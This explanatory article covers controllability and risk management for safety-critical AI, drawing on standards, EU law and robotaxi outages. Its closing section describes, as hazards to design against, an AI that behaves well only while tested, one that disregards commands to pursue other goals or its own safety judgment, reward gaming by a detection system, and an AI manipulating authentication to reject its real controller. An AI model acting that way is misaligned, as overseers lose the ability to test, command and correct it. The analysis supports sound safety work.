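# Risk management for controllability in the design of safety-critical AI systems

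## What controllability, hazard and risk mean

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include railway signalling, insulin pumps, aircraft flight controls and driverless taxis. When such a system includes an AI model, designers usually want someone or something outside the model, such as a driver, a remote operator or an automatic monitor, to be able to watch and overrule it. Controllability is the property of the system that makes this possible. Risk management for controllability means finding out how that property can fail, judging which failures matter most, and designing against them.

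Older automatic systems stayed under control largely because engineers knew in advance what the systems would do. Engineers wrote a specification, built to it, and tested the result against it. A machine-learned component has no such specification. Training data take its place, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of technical report TR 5469 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Engineers therefore cannot point to the requirement that a given behaviour was supposed to meet. In conventional software, a designer can also add a safeguard for one danger and test it by itself. When a designer adds training examples to address a danger, their effect on the model cannot be isolated, and they may weaken what it learned about another danger. Over time, conditions also diverge from the training data, as when seasons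 change or a technician replaces a sensor.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, add that older hazard analysis methods worked best for accidents caused by a broken part, in deterministic systems that did not learn. An AI model can lead to an accident even when no part is broken and the model operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

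### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the basic vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electrical, electronic and programmable equipment, and TR 5469 applies it to AI. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art.

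A driverless taxi stopped in the middle lane of an urban expressway is a hazard. The hazardous event is another car approaching from behind with too little room to brake. The harm is what the collision does to the people in both vehicles. To assess the risk, an analyst needs to know how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Safety is not defined as zero risk.

Managers often use "risk" more broadly to mean any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. TR 5469 also gives this definition but uses the one about harm instead.

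Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems and other risk-reduction measures working correctly. Protective systems deliver safety functions, which are meant to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, "in respect of a specific hazardous event". A function that protects against one event may be a hazard with respect to another. Automatic braking, for example, is a safety function for hitting an obstacle ahead but may be a hazard for being hit from behind. IEC 61508 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should first make the equipment inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. Functional safety falls under the second step, though "other risk reduction measures" can include non-technical ones, such as a trained person following a procedure.

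TR 5469 describes problems and possible methods, and acknowledges that for some AI technology nobody yet knows an adequate set of methods. ISO/IEC plans a technical specification, *Functional safety and AI systems*, as a successor. Voting on the committee draft of its third part, on examples of application, closed in April 2026.

### A vocabulary for control

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification that covers how an outside party can take control of an AI system, a topic on which IEC 61508 provides little guidance. TS 8200 defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent, which can be software. Unauthorised humans, such as hijackers, are not controllers.

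In TS 8200, an AI system does not control itself. Once designers have added the means of control, the specification treats the whole as two joined systems, one that realises the AI and one that realises the controllability, and counts the second as the "external" agent. A monitoring computer in the same car as the driving model can therefore qualify. This fits the usage in standard 22989, the general AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022), where a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works under such constraints is heteronomous, even if people rarely intervene. By that definition, most of the vehicles that newspapers call autonomous are automated and heteronomous.

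The controller acts through control points, which are the parts of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch, a software function or a subsystem that receives signals. The span of control is the subset of control points that serve a particular purpose. A robotaxi passenger's span of control for leaving the vehicle may include a door button, but their span for steering it is normally empty.

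In a transfer of control, one controller releases control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement). TS 8200 notes that the transfer does not itself apply any control. For example, a driver who has just taken the wheel from an automated system has not yet changed the car's course. Control also has a cost, which covers the resources it uses (time, space, energy, material) and its effects on the surroundings. An emergency stop, for instance, takes up road space and, at the least, startles any driver behind.

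Three terms describe the states a system can be in:

- A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control.
- An unsafe state is any state that is not a safe one.
- An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible control instructions. Broken communication, limited resources and security problems are among the causes that TS 8200 mentions.

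The word "feasible" in the definition excludes demands that no system could meet. For example, a car that fails to stop within two metres from motorway speed has not gone out of control, because no car could stop in that distance.

### Showing its state and carrying out instructions

Under TS 8200, designers achieve controllability by meeting two conditions. The system must be able to represent its state to a controller in a way that lets the controller control it. It must also be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. Cases where a system meets only one of these conditions are easy to find.

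On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, according to a preliminary police count. In the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), one passenger recounts reading on the screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody came. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) has what seems to be a longer version of the same account, in which the passenger waited ten minutes and then pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door button worked, so the passenger got out and walked. The screen had shown the car's state clearly enough, but the passenger had no way to change that state beyond opening the door.

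A taxi passenger was arguably never an authorised controller of the driving. A police officer directing traffic is a better candidate. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, issued a recall because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections under manual control. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, mentions one car that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. The officers at such a scene can see where the car is and where it is heading, but their instructions do not reliably affect what it does.

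TR 5469 gives an example of the reverse case. An automated car is driving very carefully because there is black ice on the road. The driver does not know about the ice, cannot understand the caution, and takes over. The car accepts the instruction, which puts the driver in danger. The driver could see the car's speed and position but did not know the reason for the speed. Displaying everything would be a poor remedy, since the same report warns that a high degree of transparency can confuse people through information overload. The condition is about the controller's ability to control, so the designer has to work out which parts of the state a controller needs for each decision.

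Control can also be of little use even when both conditions hold. When a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars met traffic lights that had gone dark. The cars were designed to treat these as four-way stops and occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests arrived in a spike and staff answered late, which added to the congestion. By Waymo's account, the cars could still report their situation and act on an answer. TS 8200 sets no deadline in either condition, though its introduction says that a transfer of control should ideally happen within reasonable limits of time. For a safety-critical system, the requirement itself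 has to include a deadline, so that the controller can see the system's state and change it before the harm occurs.

### Other meanings of "control"

A good deal of confusion in this field comes from four neighbouring ideas that share the word or get mixed up with it.

Road-vehicle engineers will think first of controllability as used in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, defines this as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the persons involved, possibly with outside support. Those persons can be the driver, the passengers or people near the vehicle. Engineers grade this ability and use the grade as one input when they rank hazards. In TS 8200, controllability depends on whether a controller can change what the machine does, rather than on whether people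 can escape the harm by any means. For example, a slow delivery robot with no stop button and no remote link is highly controllable in the ISO 26262 sense, because pedestrians can easily step around it, but hardly controllable in the TS 8200 sense.

The ISO 26262 definition of controllability also fits driverless vehicles badly, because it assumes that someone is there to react. *Controllability and Driving Automation*, a paper from the vehicle engineers' association SAE, describes a dilemma for analysts. They can assume the worst case, in which nobody can control the hazardous event, and accept very stringent requirements, or they can classify the risk by another method and no longer conform to the standard. The paper favours updating the definition to cover cases where no human can intervene.

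Controllability has an older and more exact meaning in control theory. A linear system has the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is a list of the n numbers that make up the state, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The system is controllable if, for any two states, some input can drive it from one to the other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman's test is whether the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that its columns span all n dimensions of the state. For example, the state of a cart on a rail is its position and velocity, and the input is its acceleration. Then B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 0), which span the plane, so the cart is controllable. The companion property, observability, holds if someone can work out the system's state from a record of its inputs and outputs over a period of time.

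Kalman's test resembles the two conditions in TS 8200, but the resemblance can mislead. TS 8200 does not require every state to be reachable, since a system has no need to reach dangerous ones. Kalman's test does not limit the size of the input or set a deadline. Suppose the cart is moving at 10 metres per second towards a buffer 5 metres away, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop, so it will hit the buffer even though it is fully controllable by the rank test. Safety depends on whether a controller can get the system from its present state into a safe one before harm occurs, with the brakes it has.

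Engineers also cannot directly apply such tests to a neural network. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that classical system analysis works on explicit equations, whereas a learned model represents its behaviour implicitly. They point to partial successes, such as predictive safety filters, which build on a standard control engineering technique and already help keep some AI systems safe. Designers can also restrict the AI, or switch to a conventional system, whenever it crosses a safety threshold. This approach applies more widely but gives up some of the AI's capability.

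"Risk control" is different again. In IEC 61508, it is a repeated cycle of assessing and reducing risk. In ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, control is an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk. For example, a company that runs its robotaxis only in dry weather is controlling a risk, but that rule doesn't enable anyone to stop a moving car. TS 8200 explicitly distinguishes both usages from its own.

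TS 8200 calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" for human oversight. People cannot oversee a system they can neither observe nor act on, but a system can have excellent control points without anyone competent to use them. Since a controller may be a machine, a system can even be controllable without any human oversight. Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee lower risk. TR 5469 uses its example of a driver on black ice to show that a person's intervention can add a new risk.

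### Uncertain states, and the circle between safety and control

The definitions in TS 8200 are mostly sensible, but two are hard to apply to a learned system.

A note to the definition of an unsafe state classes uncertain states as a subset of unsafe ones. For a valve, this is ordinary caution, since a valve should be assumed to be in the dangerous position if its sensor cannot show whether it is open or shut. A learned system's state is rarely as certain as a valve's. Ullrich and colleagues observe that the performance of data-based models drops rapidly outside their training conditions, and that small departures from those conditions are to be expected in physical systems because of signal noise, production tolerances or recalibration. TR 5469 similarly notes that in complex surroundings it is difficult to ensure that a model reacts appropriately to every possible situation. Under a strict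 reading of the note, a driving model would be in an unsafe state for much of the time it operates.

TS 8200 does not define "uncertain state", so the term could be read more mildly, as referring to uncertainty about which state the system is in and not about the quality of each output. The specification's advice to map continuous parameters onto a limited set of discrete states supports this reading. Qualified people should be able to observe each state, defined operations should lead into it, and it should last long enough for testing. A designer could then make "obstacle detection below the agreed confidence" a state of its own, with a planned response. This is probably the only workable interpretation, but much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the threshold. A cautious threshold causes needless stops, each with its own cost of control, while a lax one lets doubtful situations pass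 as safe. Whatever the threshold, the planned response is not triggered when the model is wrong but confident.

The note also fits poorly with IEC 61508, which treats safety as a matter of degree up to a tolerable limit. A small uncertainty about a minor harm can fall well within that limit, but TS 8200 classifies states only as safe or unsafe.

The other problem is that the definition of a safe state is partly circular. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to loss of control, so a system that is no longer under control is unsafe even while it does no damage. This differs from usual practice in machine safety, where the standard safe state is a machine with the power off, and few people would worry that such a machine doesn't respond to commands.

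The stoppage in Wuhan suggests that the stricter definition has merit. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published a hundred days after the event, attributes the stoppage to a loss of communication between the cars and their cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping in place. The cars stood on main roads and ring roads, several drivers ran into them from behind, and one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before the traffic police got them out. The police reported no injuries. FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. If it is right, the designers had treated standing still as the safe state, and the company could not move the cars when standing still turned out to be dangerous. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, finished in June 2026, requires automated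 driving systems to use their own on-board systems to handle unstable communication, rather than rely on remote assistance.

Barrett and colleagues connect safety and control in the opposite direction, using STAMP, an accident model from safety engineering that treats organisations and machines together as control structures. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within its safety constraints, and a system with controls to enforce those constraints violates them only because control has been lost. Every unsafe condition in STAMP therefore implies a loss of control. The converse follows from TS 8200, where every loss of control implies an unsafe condition. If both are accepted, a system is unsafe exactly when control has been lost. Even under the TS 8200 definition alone, evidence that a system stays in safe states is also evidence that it stays controllable, so a designer cannot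 present the two to an assessor as independent reasons for confidence.

Deciding where loss of control belongs in the chain from hazard to harm helps keep the terms apart. Barrett and colleagues report a view that loss of control is itself a harm, because losing control over an AI is psychologically damaging whatever happens next. They contrast this with the more common view that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. The IEC 61508 definitions fit the common view better, since they limit "harm" to injury and damage. In these terms, a hazard to control is a condition in which the controller can no longer observe, command or stop the system in time. Its risk depends on the injury or damage that could follow. For example, a lost radio link poses very little risk when a taxi is parked in its depot, but a great deal when the taxi is in the middle lane of a ring road.

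## How risk management is built into the design process

Most safety standards start from how a product will be used rather than from its parts, because the risk of a fault depends on where it happens. Losing the radio link, for example, is almost harmless when the taxi is in a depot but dangerous when it is on a ring road. Designers first describe the intended use and the misuse they can foresee. They then identify hazards, estimate the risk of each one, reduce the risks that are too high, and verify that the reductions work. They repeat these steps until the remaining risk is tolerable, and again whenever something important changes.

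The risk management loop is the same for a sharp edge as for a failed command link, and following it doesn't guarantee that a team will consider control. But each step is the natural place for a particular decision about control, and a team that skips that decision will usually find it harder to make later.

### A decision about control at each step

The description of intended use should state who or what the controllers are and where they will be, since ISO/IEC TS 8200 leaves this open. For a robotaxi, the candidates include remote staff, an on-board monitor and a police officer at a closed road. If the description leaves out the officer, later designers have no reason to make the car able to follow the officer's signals. Foreseeable misuse includes misuse of the controls. Some passengers will press an emergency stop because they want to get out at the next corner, and a remote operator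 with a long queue may approve requests without looking at the images. The designer may therefore have the passenger's button make the car pull over rather than brake in its lane.

Vagueness at this step causes serious problems in a learned system. TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) notes that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification. Developers should therefore bound the operational domain as precisely as they can, either as a space of possible inputs or as a profile of real-world use.

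Hazard identification should determine which parts of the system's state a controller must see and which control points the system needs. If remote staff can lose the link to a car, for instance, the car needs a control point that works without the link. Hazards also exist during development, before a system goes on sale. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving a score. TR 5469 warns about such a system trying random settings on an industrial process while connected to the dangerous equipment. In that case the developers are the controllers, and they need their own stop control.

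Risk estimation should determine how quickly and reliably control must work, and for how many systems at once. Capacity mattered when traffic lights went dark in San Francisco. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car. They can clear 20 requests a minute, which is enough if the cars send five. If a power cut makes 200 cars send a request in the same minute, the last car waits about ten minutes. An estimate that treats requests as independent events will greatly underestimate the probability of a surge that the staff cannot handle.

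Designers should use risk reduction to decide how much a system relies on a person to keep it safe. When the IEC 61508 order is applied to control, the first step is to make intervention unnecessary, for example by limiting a vehicle to a speed at which a collision does little harm. The second step is to add a protective device, such as a monitor that can apply the brakes through its own circuit. TR 5469 offers methods for AI in protective devices, but none for AI that designers use to make equipment inherently safe or to inform its users.

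Verification should determine whether the team keeps the chosen control or returns to an earlier step. Testers must be able to cause failures deliberately, so the design needs ways to cut a link, freeze a sensor or delay a command. TR 5469 favours simulation partly because testers can inject combinations of faults that they could not produce in the real world. Physical tests are slower and more expensive, but they can reveal hazards that the original analysis missed, and the team then repeats the process for each one.

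Before release, the team should also decide which later changes require a new analysis, and who has the authority to halt the system or return it to an earlier version. Some changes do not appear in the model's inputs. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If someone increases the machine's speed, the operator needs a wider margin, but the sensor readings look the same, so the model continues to accept distances that are now too short. A monitor that checks only the inputs would not detect the change. The team therefore needs a rule that changes to the machine trigger a new analysis, in addition to any software alarm.

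### What is left after a late start

Designers can make a machine inherently safer as long as its speed, weight, layout and task can still be changed. They can add an independent brake or a second radio link as long as there is room for the extra sensor, wiring, power supply and software interface. They can add instructions and training as late as the day before delivery. A team that starts its risk analysis only once the prototype is finished therefore tends to end up with warnings and training, even if nobody argued that these were the best measures.

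Warnings are the weakest measures against hazards that threaten a person's control of the system, because they help only someone who has controls and enough time to use them. The passenger in Wuhan had read an accurate message on the screen but had no way to move the car.

A robotaxi company can send new driving software to its whole fleet, which makes late repairs easier than they were for a machine tool with fixed relays. But an update can only use the brakes, sensors and links that the vehicle already has, and a repair that relies on new training data can disturb what the model learned about other dangers. TR 5469 calls updating software a significant undertaking where functional safety is involved, and it places the planning of updates in the earliest stages of system design. The companies best able to fix control problems after release are probably those that prepared for it early, for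 instance by defining an interface through which a supervisor can overrule the model.

### Where TS 8200 places controllability

TS 8200 follows the general AI life cycle in standard 22989 and allows designers to work on controllability at every stage. Its chapter on design and implementation begins with principles, followed by one clause on the inception stage, six on the design stage and one on the development stage. Risk management is the subject of one of the six design clauses, and the others cover general matters, approach, architecture, training data and safety-critical systems. A separate chapter on verification and validation follows, with functional and non-functional tests of controllability and a "retrospective" validation.

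Under this arrangement, most of the decisions come before anyone writes code or trains a model. This is consistent with the overview chapter. Designers should identify the system's states during design and development, and during design and implementation they can set the exact points at which control can be transferred.

A designer of a safety-critical system can learn from TS 8200 what to provide and roughly when, but will need another standard for the method of finding and ranking risks. The clauses on risk management and safety-critical systems fit on a single page, along with the clauses on architecture and training data and the start of the one on development. The chapter on the characteristics of control, by comparison, runs to about ten pages.

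### Matching the AI life cycle to the safety life cycle

TR 5469 approaches the same problem through functional safety, adapting the traditional safety life cycle to AI. Its principle is that a system needs the same level of safety whether or not it contains AI. Developers handle the conventional parts under existing standards and look for ways to close the gaps in the rest. They may also adapt the conventional V-model, which pairs each level of specification with a level of testing, to repeated cycles of learning, provided that they revalidate after each change.

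Annex D of the technical report matches the phases of IEC 61508 to the processes in ISO/IEC 5338, the standard on AI life cycles. These are some of the entries:

| Safety phase in IEC 61508 | AI process in ISO/IEC 5338 |
|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | Risk management |
| Overall safety requirements | Stakeholder needs; system requirements |
| Allocation of safety requirements | Architecture definition; stakeholder needs; system requirements |
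| Software design and development | Knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation |
| System safety validation | Validation; continuous validation |
| Overall modification and retrofit | Maintenance |

A company with an established safety process can keep much of it when designing AI systems, but data poses a problem.

AI data engineering appears only alongside software design and development, after the team has written the safety requirements and allocated them to parts of the system. But if training data stand in for a specification, choosing them is partly writing requirements and belongs several phases earlier. The advice in TR 5469 also supports choosing data earlier. It says developers should check that every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis has corresponding data, and that the test data cover the reasonable variations of each risky situation. They should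 also check that the data are plentiful and diverse enough, and that the results stay stable under the input variations they expect. A team that leaves these checks until the software phase may have to collect its data again.

The amount of test data needed can be large, and TR 5469 derives it partly from the probability of risk reduction that the hazard analysis requires. If a model fails with probability p on each independent test case, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to fall to 5 per cent, n has to be about 3/p. A team that wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car misses a police officer's raised hand less than once in 10,000 times therefore needs about 30,000 independent examples without a single miss. The team is unlikely to have that many examples available if it discovers the requirement during software development.

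Hazard analysis also depends on data. An annex of the technical report lists exceptional cases from trial training runs as one source for finding risky situations. Teams therefore cannot complete the hazard analysis and the data set in strict sequence. They should expect to start with a provisional data set and revise both the hazard list and the data as they learn from it.

Annex D places modification under maintenance alone, which fits retraining even worse, because retraining can involve new data, a new model and new behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change. Other parts of TR 5469 are stricter. The original safety plan should provide for changes, for example through a protocol for what developers will do when the model changes, and developers should revalidate the complete system if the impact requires it. The report's example classification also allows AI to learn during operation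 only if developers have isolated it, in a "sandbox" or by similar means, so that it has no effect on a safety function, even indirectly. It therefore seems better to treat retraining as a return to hazard analysis and to reserve "maintenance" for work that leaves the model unchanged.

### Articles 9 and 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the loop a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, take in data from the market, and adopt measures against the risks. Read literally, the identification step covers only the intended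 purpose and foreseeable misuse enters at the estimation step, but in practice a provider has to identify the risk of a misuse before estimating it.

Article 9 ranks the measures much as IEC 61508 does. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then mitigates those it cannot eliminate, and finally gives information and, where appropriate, training to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Under Recital 65 of the Act, however, providers need not give the AI system specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although the recital encourages them to consider it.

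Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. This includes being able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must identify measures that it will build into the system, when technically feasible, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

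Articles 9 and 14 work together if the provider treats oversight as one output of the risk analysis. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements, so the provider needs the results of Article 9 to know which risks the overseer should address. Article 9 also limits the choice that Article 14 appears to give the provider between building oversight measures into the system and specifying measures for the deployer to implement. If a built-in control would reduce the risk and is technically feasible, the ranking in Article 9 makes it hard to defend putting all oversight into a manual.

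Article 14 differs from TS 8200 in two ways that matter to a designer. It requires oversight by natural persons, whereas a controller in TS 8200 can be a machine. An automatic monitor that brakes a vehicle is therefore a risk-reduction measure under Article 9 but does not by itself satisfy Article 14. Article 14 also requires the stop to end in a safe state. If the article applied to cars, a button that halts a car in the middle lane of a ring road would probably not comply.

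### Dates, exceptions and missing standards

Articles 9 and 14 of the AI Act do not apply directly to robotaxis, the source of many of the best-documented failures of control. For products under certain sector laws, including those on motor vehicles and civil aviation, the Act leaves the requirements to the sector rules, which are to take both articles into account in due course.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of Articles 9 and 14 of the AI Act without changing their text. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply, the articles now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they now apply from August 2, 2028.

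The requirements generally do not apply to systems already on the market before those dates until their design changes significantly. If even one unit was on the market by then, the exception covers every unit of the same type and model. This could discourage a company from improving control on an older product, since a significant redesign would make all the requirements apply. Whether retraining counts as a significant design change will probably depend on how much it alters the system.

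The amendment also makes the description of intended use matter more. A component now counts as having a safety function if the purpose determined by its provider is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. AI intended solely for convenience or efficiency does not count. The legislators limited this loophole by adding that a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its intended purpose.

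The main reason for the delay was a shortage of standards. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has formally recognised for a law, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements. In 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting one such standard on risk management (prEN 18228) and another on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). In July 2026 the European Union still described standards, common specifications and alternative guidance as delayed. A provider that designs oversight before these are available has to interpret "commensurate with the risks" for itself and may have to revise a design whose hardware is already fixed.

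Companies subject to both the AI Act and a sector law can combine the two risk-management processes. The European Commission has until August 1, 2027 to publish guidelines on how to do this. By August 2, it must also specify where sector law already protects people equally well, so that parts of the Act, potentially including Articles 9 and 14, need not apply in full.

### Medical devices and machinery compared

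ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, prescribes a process but leaves the manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk under a written policy. The manufacturer then identifies hazards, traces the sequences of events that expose someone to them, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It considers measures to reduce risk in much the same order as under IEC 61508. It verifies that each measure is in the final product and works, and checks whether the measure has created a new hazard. The manufacturer then feeds information from production and use back into the analysis.

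An annex to ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into two factors, P = P₁ × P₂. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. A user's control over the device mainly affects P₂. Suppose that a learned model in an insulin pump sets a dangerous dose on one day in 10,000, and that patients miss the alarm or stop the pump too late in one case out of ten. The probability of harm is 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000 per day. If the fault that corrupts the dose also silences the alarm, P₂ rises to nearly 1 and the probability of harm rises almost tenfold. A manufacturer can discover and record this problem by following the standard, but the standard does not require the alarm and dosing to be separate.

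The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, works the other way round. It also requires a risk assessment, but it then specifies results that certain control systems must achieve. It applies from January 20, 2027. For control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", the regulation requires that:

- the system does not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space;
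- software that performs a safety function can record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year;
- it is possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover any hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour that are foreseeable when it goes on the market. The assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the operator nor the machine may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A separate rule for autonomous mobile machinery requires a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely, stop and start the machine, or move it to a safe position. The cars in Wuhan had no such function for moving them to a safe position, but the regulation does not cover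 road taxis.

The machinery rules are more demanding on controllability than ISO 14971, because a manufacturer cannot satisfy them without providing some means of control. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, its special rules would not cover a model that is trained in the factory and then frozen, because the model does not evolve in use, although its behaviour may be just as hard to predict. ISO 14971 does cover the frozen model, but a manufacturer can produce an orderly risk file under it without ever considering loss of control. A medical-device team could reasonably use the machinery list as prompts for its own hazard analysis.

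The law on AI in machinery changed in 2026. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes a late and long-contested amendment under which the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, that applies by August 2, 2028. The act must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 9 and 14. Until dedicated machinery standards exist, manufacturers may rely on any available harmonised standards under the AI Act.

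### From guidance to requirements

None of these laws sets out how an engineer can show that a neural network is fit to perform a safety function. TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, describes a scope close to that of TR 5469. Both cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 1 also covers the use of AI tools for verification, and it adds architectures to the list of subjects. Engineers are to use the specification together with the functional-safety standards that apply to their product, so it will not replace IEC 61508 or related standards.

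After the committee vote in April 2026, Part 3 still needed another vote before ISO/IEC could publish it. Until the specification is published, a designer can follow TR 5469 but cannot claim conformity with it, because it contains no requirements.

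## What can take control away

Control over a machine works as a loop. Sensors report the machine's state to a controller, which decides what to do and sends a command through an actuator, such as a brake or a software update, to change what the machine does. Barrett and colleagues examine each part of this loop and list ways in which an AI inside the machine could make that part inadequate. They describe the list as preliminary. It covers only a simple loop with human controllers during operation, and leaves out systems in which people share control with an automatic controller.

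If handovers between controllers are added to the loop, hazards to control fall into five classes, according to the link that breaks:

| Broken link | What goes wrong | AI features that feed it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The controller cannot see the system's state, or sees a false one | Opacity, drift |
| Command | An instruction does not arrive, or the system does not carry it out | Continued learning, goals that differ from the intended ones |
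| Handover | Nobody is sure who holds the control points | Speed |
| Decision | The controller lacks the time, knowledge, capacity or will to act | Speed, opacity, drift, dependence |
| Effect | The intervention itself causes harm | Opacity, dependence |

One event can belong to several classes, and Barrett and colleagues stress that most of their scenarios involve more than one part of the loop. The classes are still worth separating because they need different remedies. For example, a second radio link does not help a remote operator who misunderstands the situation.

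ISO/IEC TS 8200 lists four reasons why a system may enter an out-of-control state: communication interruption, "system defection" (apparently meaning a defect), resource limitation and security. The list is open-ended, but all four mainly concern the command link. A car whose remote operator is busy with other cars is not out of control in this sense, because it would still carry out any instruction it received. A designer who works only from the list could miss every hazard in which the system would carry out the right instruction but nobody gives it in time.

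### When the controller sees too little, or something false

Engineers can usually find out why conventional software made a decision by tracing through its code, but they often cannot do this with a complex learned model. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that a system's account of its own decision may be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. Barrett and colleagues expect monitoring during operation to rely mostly on outward behaviour, because methods for examining a model's internals are better suited to development.

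One common safeguard is to have the system request human help when it is uncertain. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), from a German institute for occupational safety, explains why this can fail. A classifier divides its inputs with a decision boundary, for example between "person" and "no person", and an input's distance from that boundary can serve as a measure of confidence. But the distance is meaningful only where training data are plentiful, because where they are sparse the position of the boundary is close to guesswork. A model can therefore report high confidence in a situation unlike anything in its training data, and the controller receives no request for help.

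Drift damages observation more slowly. Controllers act on what Barrett and colleagues call a process model, which for a human controller is the person's understanding of how the system behaves. If the system's surroundings come to differ from its training data and monitoring misses the change, the controller keeps relying on an outdated understanding, even though every reading on the display may be accurate.

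A reading can also look good for the wrong reason. TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system that earns a reward for detecting people. It scores highest by following people it has already found, so it may miss critical events elsewhere. An operator who watched only the number of detections would see excellent performance. Attackers can also falsify observations. The same report cites research in which stickers on physical objects made a model's output differ sharply from the correct one. A controller who relied on the wrong output would be misled.

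The most troubling entry in Barrett and colleagues' list is an AI that recognises when people are testing it, behaves as intended during the tests and pursues other goals afterwards. They present this as a scenario and cite no accident in which it happened. If it did happen, test results would show only how the AI behaves when it knows it is being tested, and more testing of the same kind would not help much.

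### When the command has no effect

Many command failures are ordinary engineering problems. Commands to AI systems will probably travel over internet connections, where delays, limited bandwidth and transmission errors can interfere with them. When the command is a software update, it may also be delayed while people test and approve it, and the old behaviour continues in the meantime.

Other failures are specific to AI. The AI receives a command but does not carry it out because its developers optimised it for only some of the intended goals, or because it ranks those goals differently or pursues others. Barrett and colleagues also include cases in which the AI disregards a command because obeying would violate a safety constraint. The AI may be right, and people may be safer, but the controller no longer determines what the system does. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises a similar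 possibility for driverless taxis, where remote staff may be unable to suggest anything the car's software will accept.

A system has to check who sent a command before acting on it. This check protects against hijackers, but it also adds a way for control to fail, because an AI that could manipulate the check might treat its real controller as an impostor.

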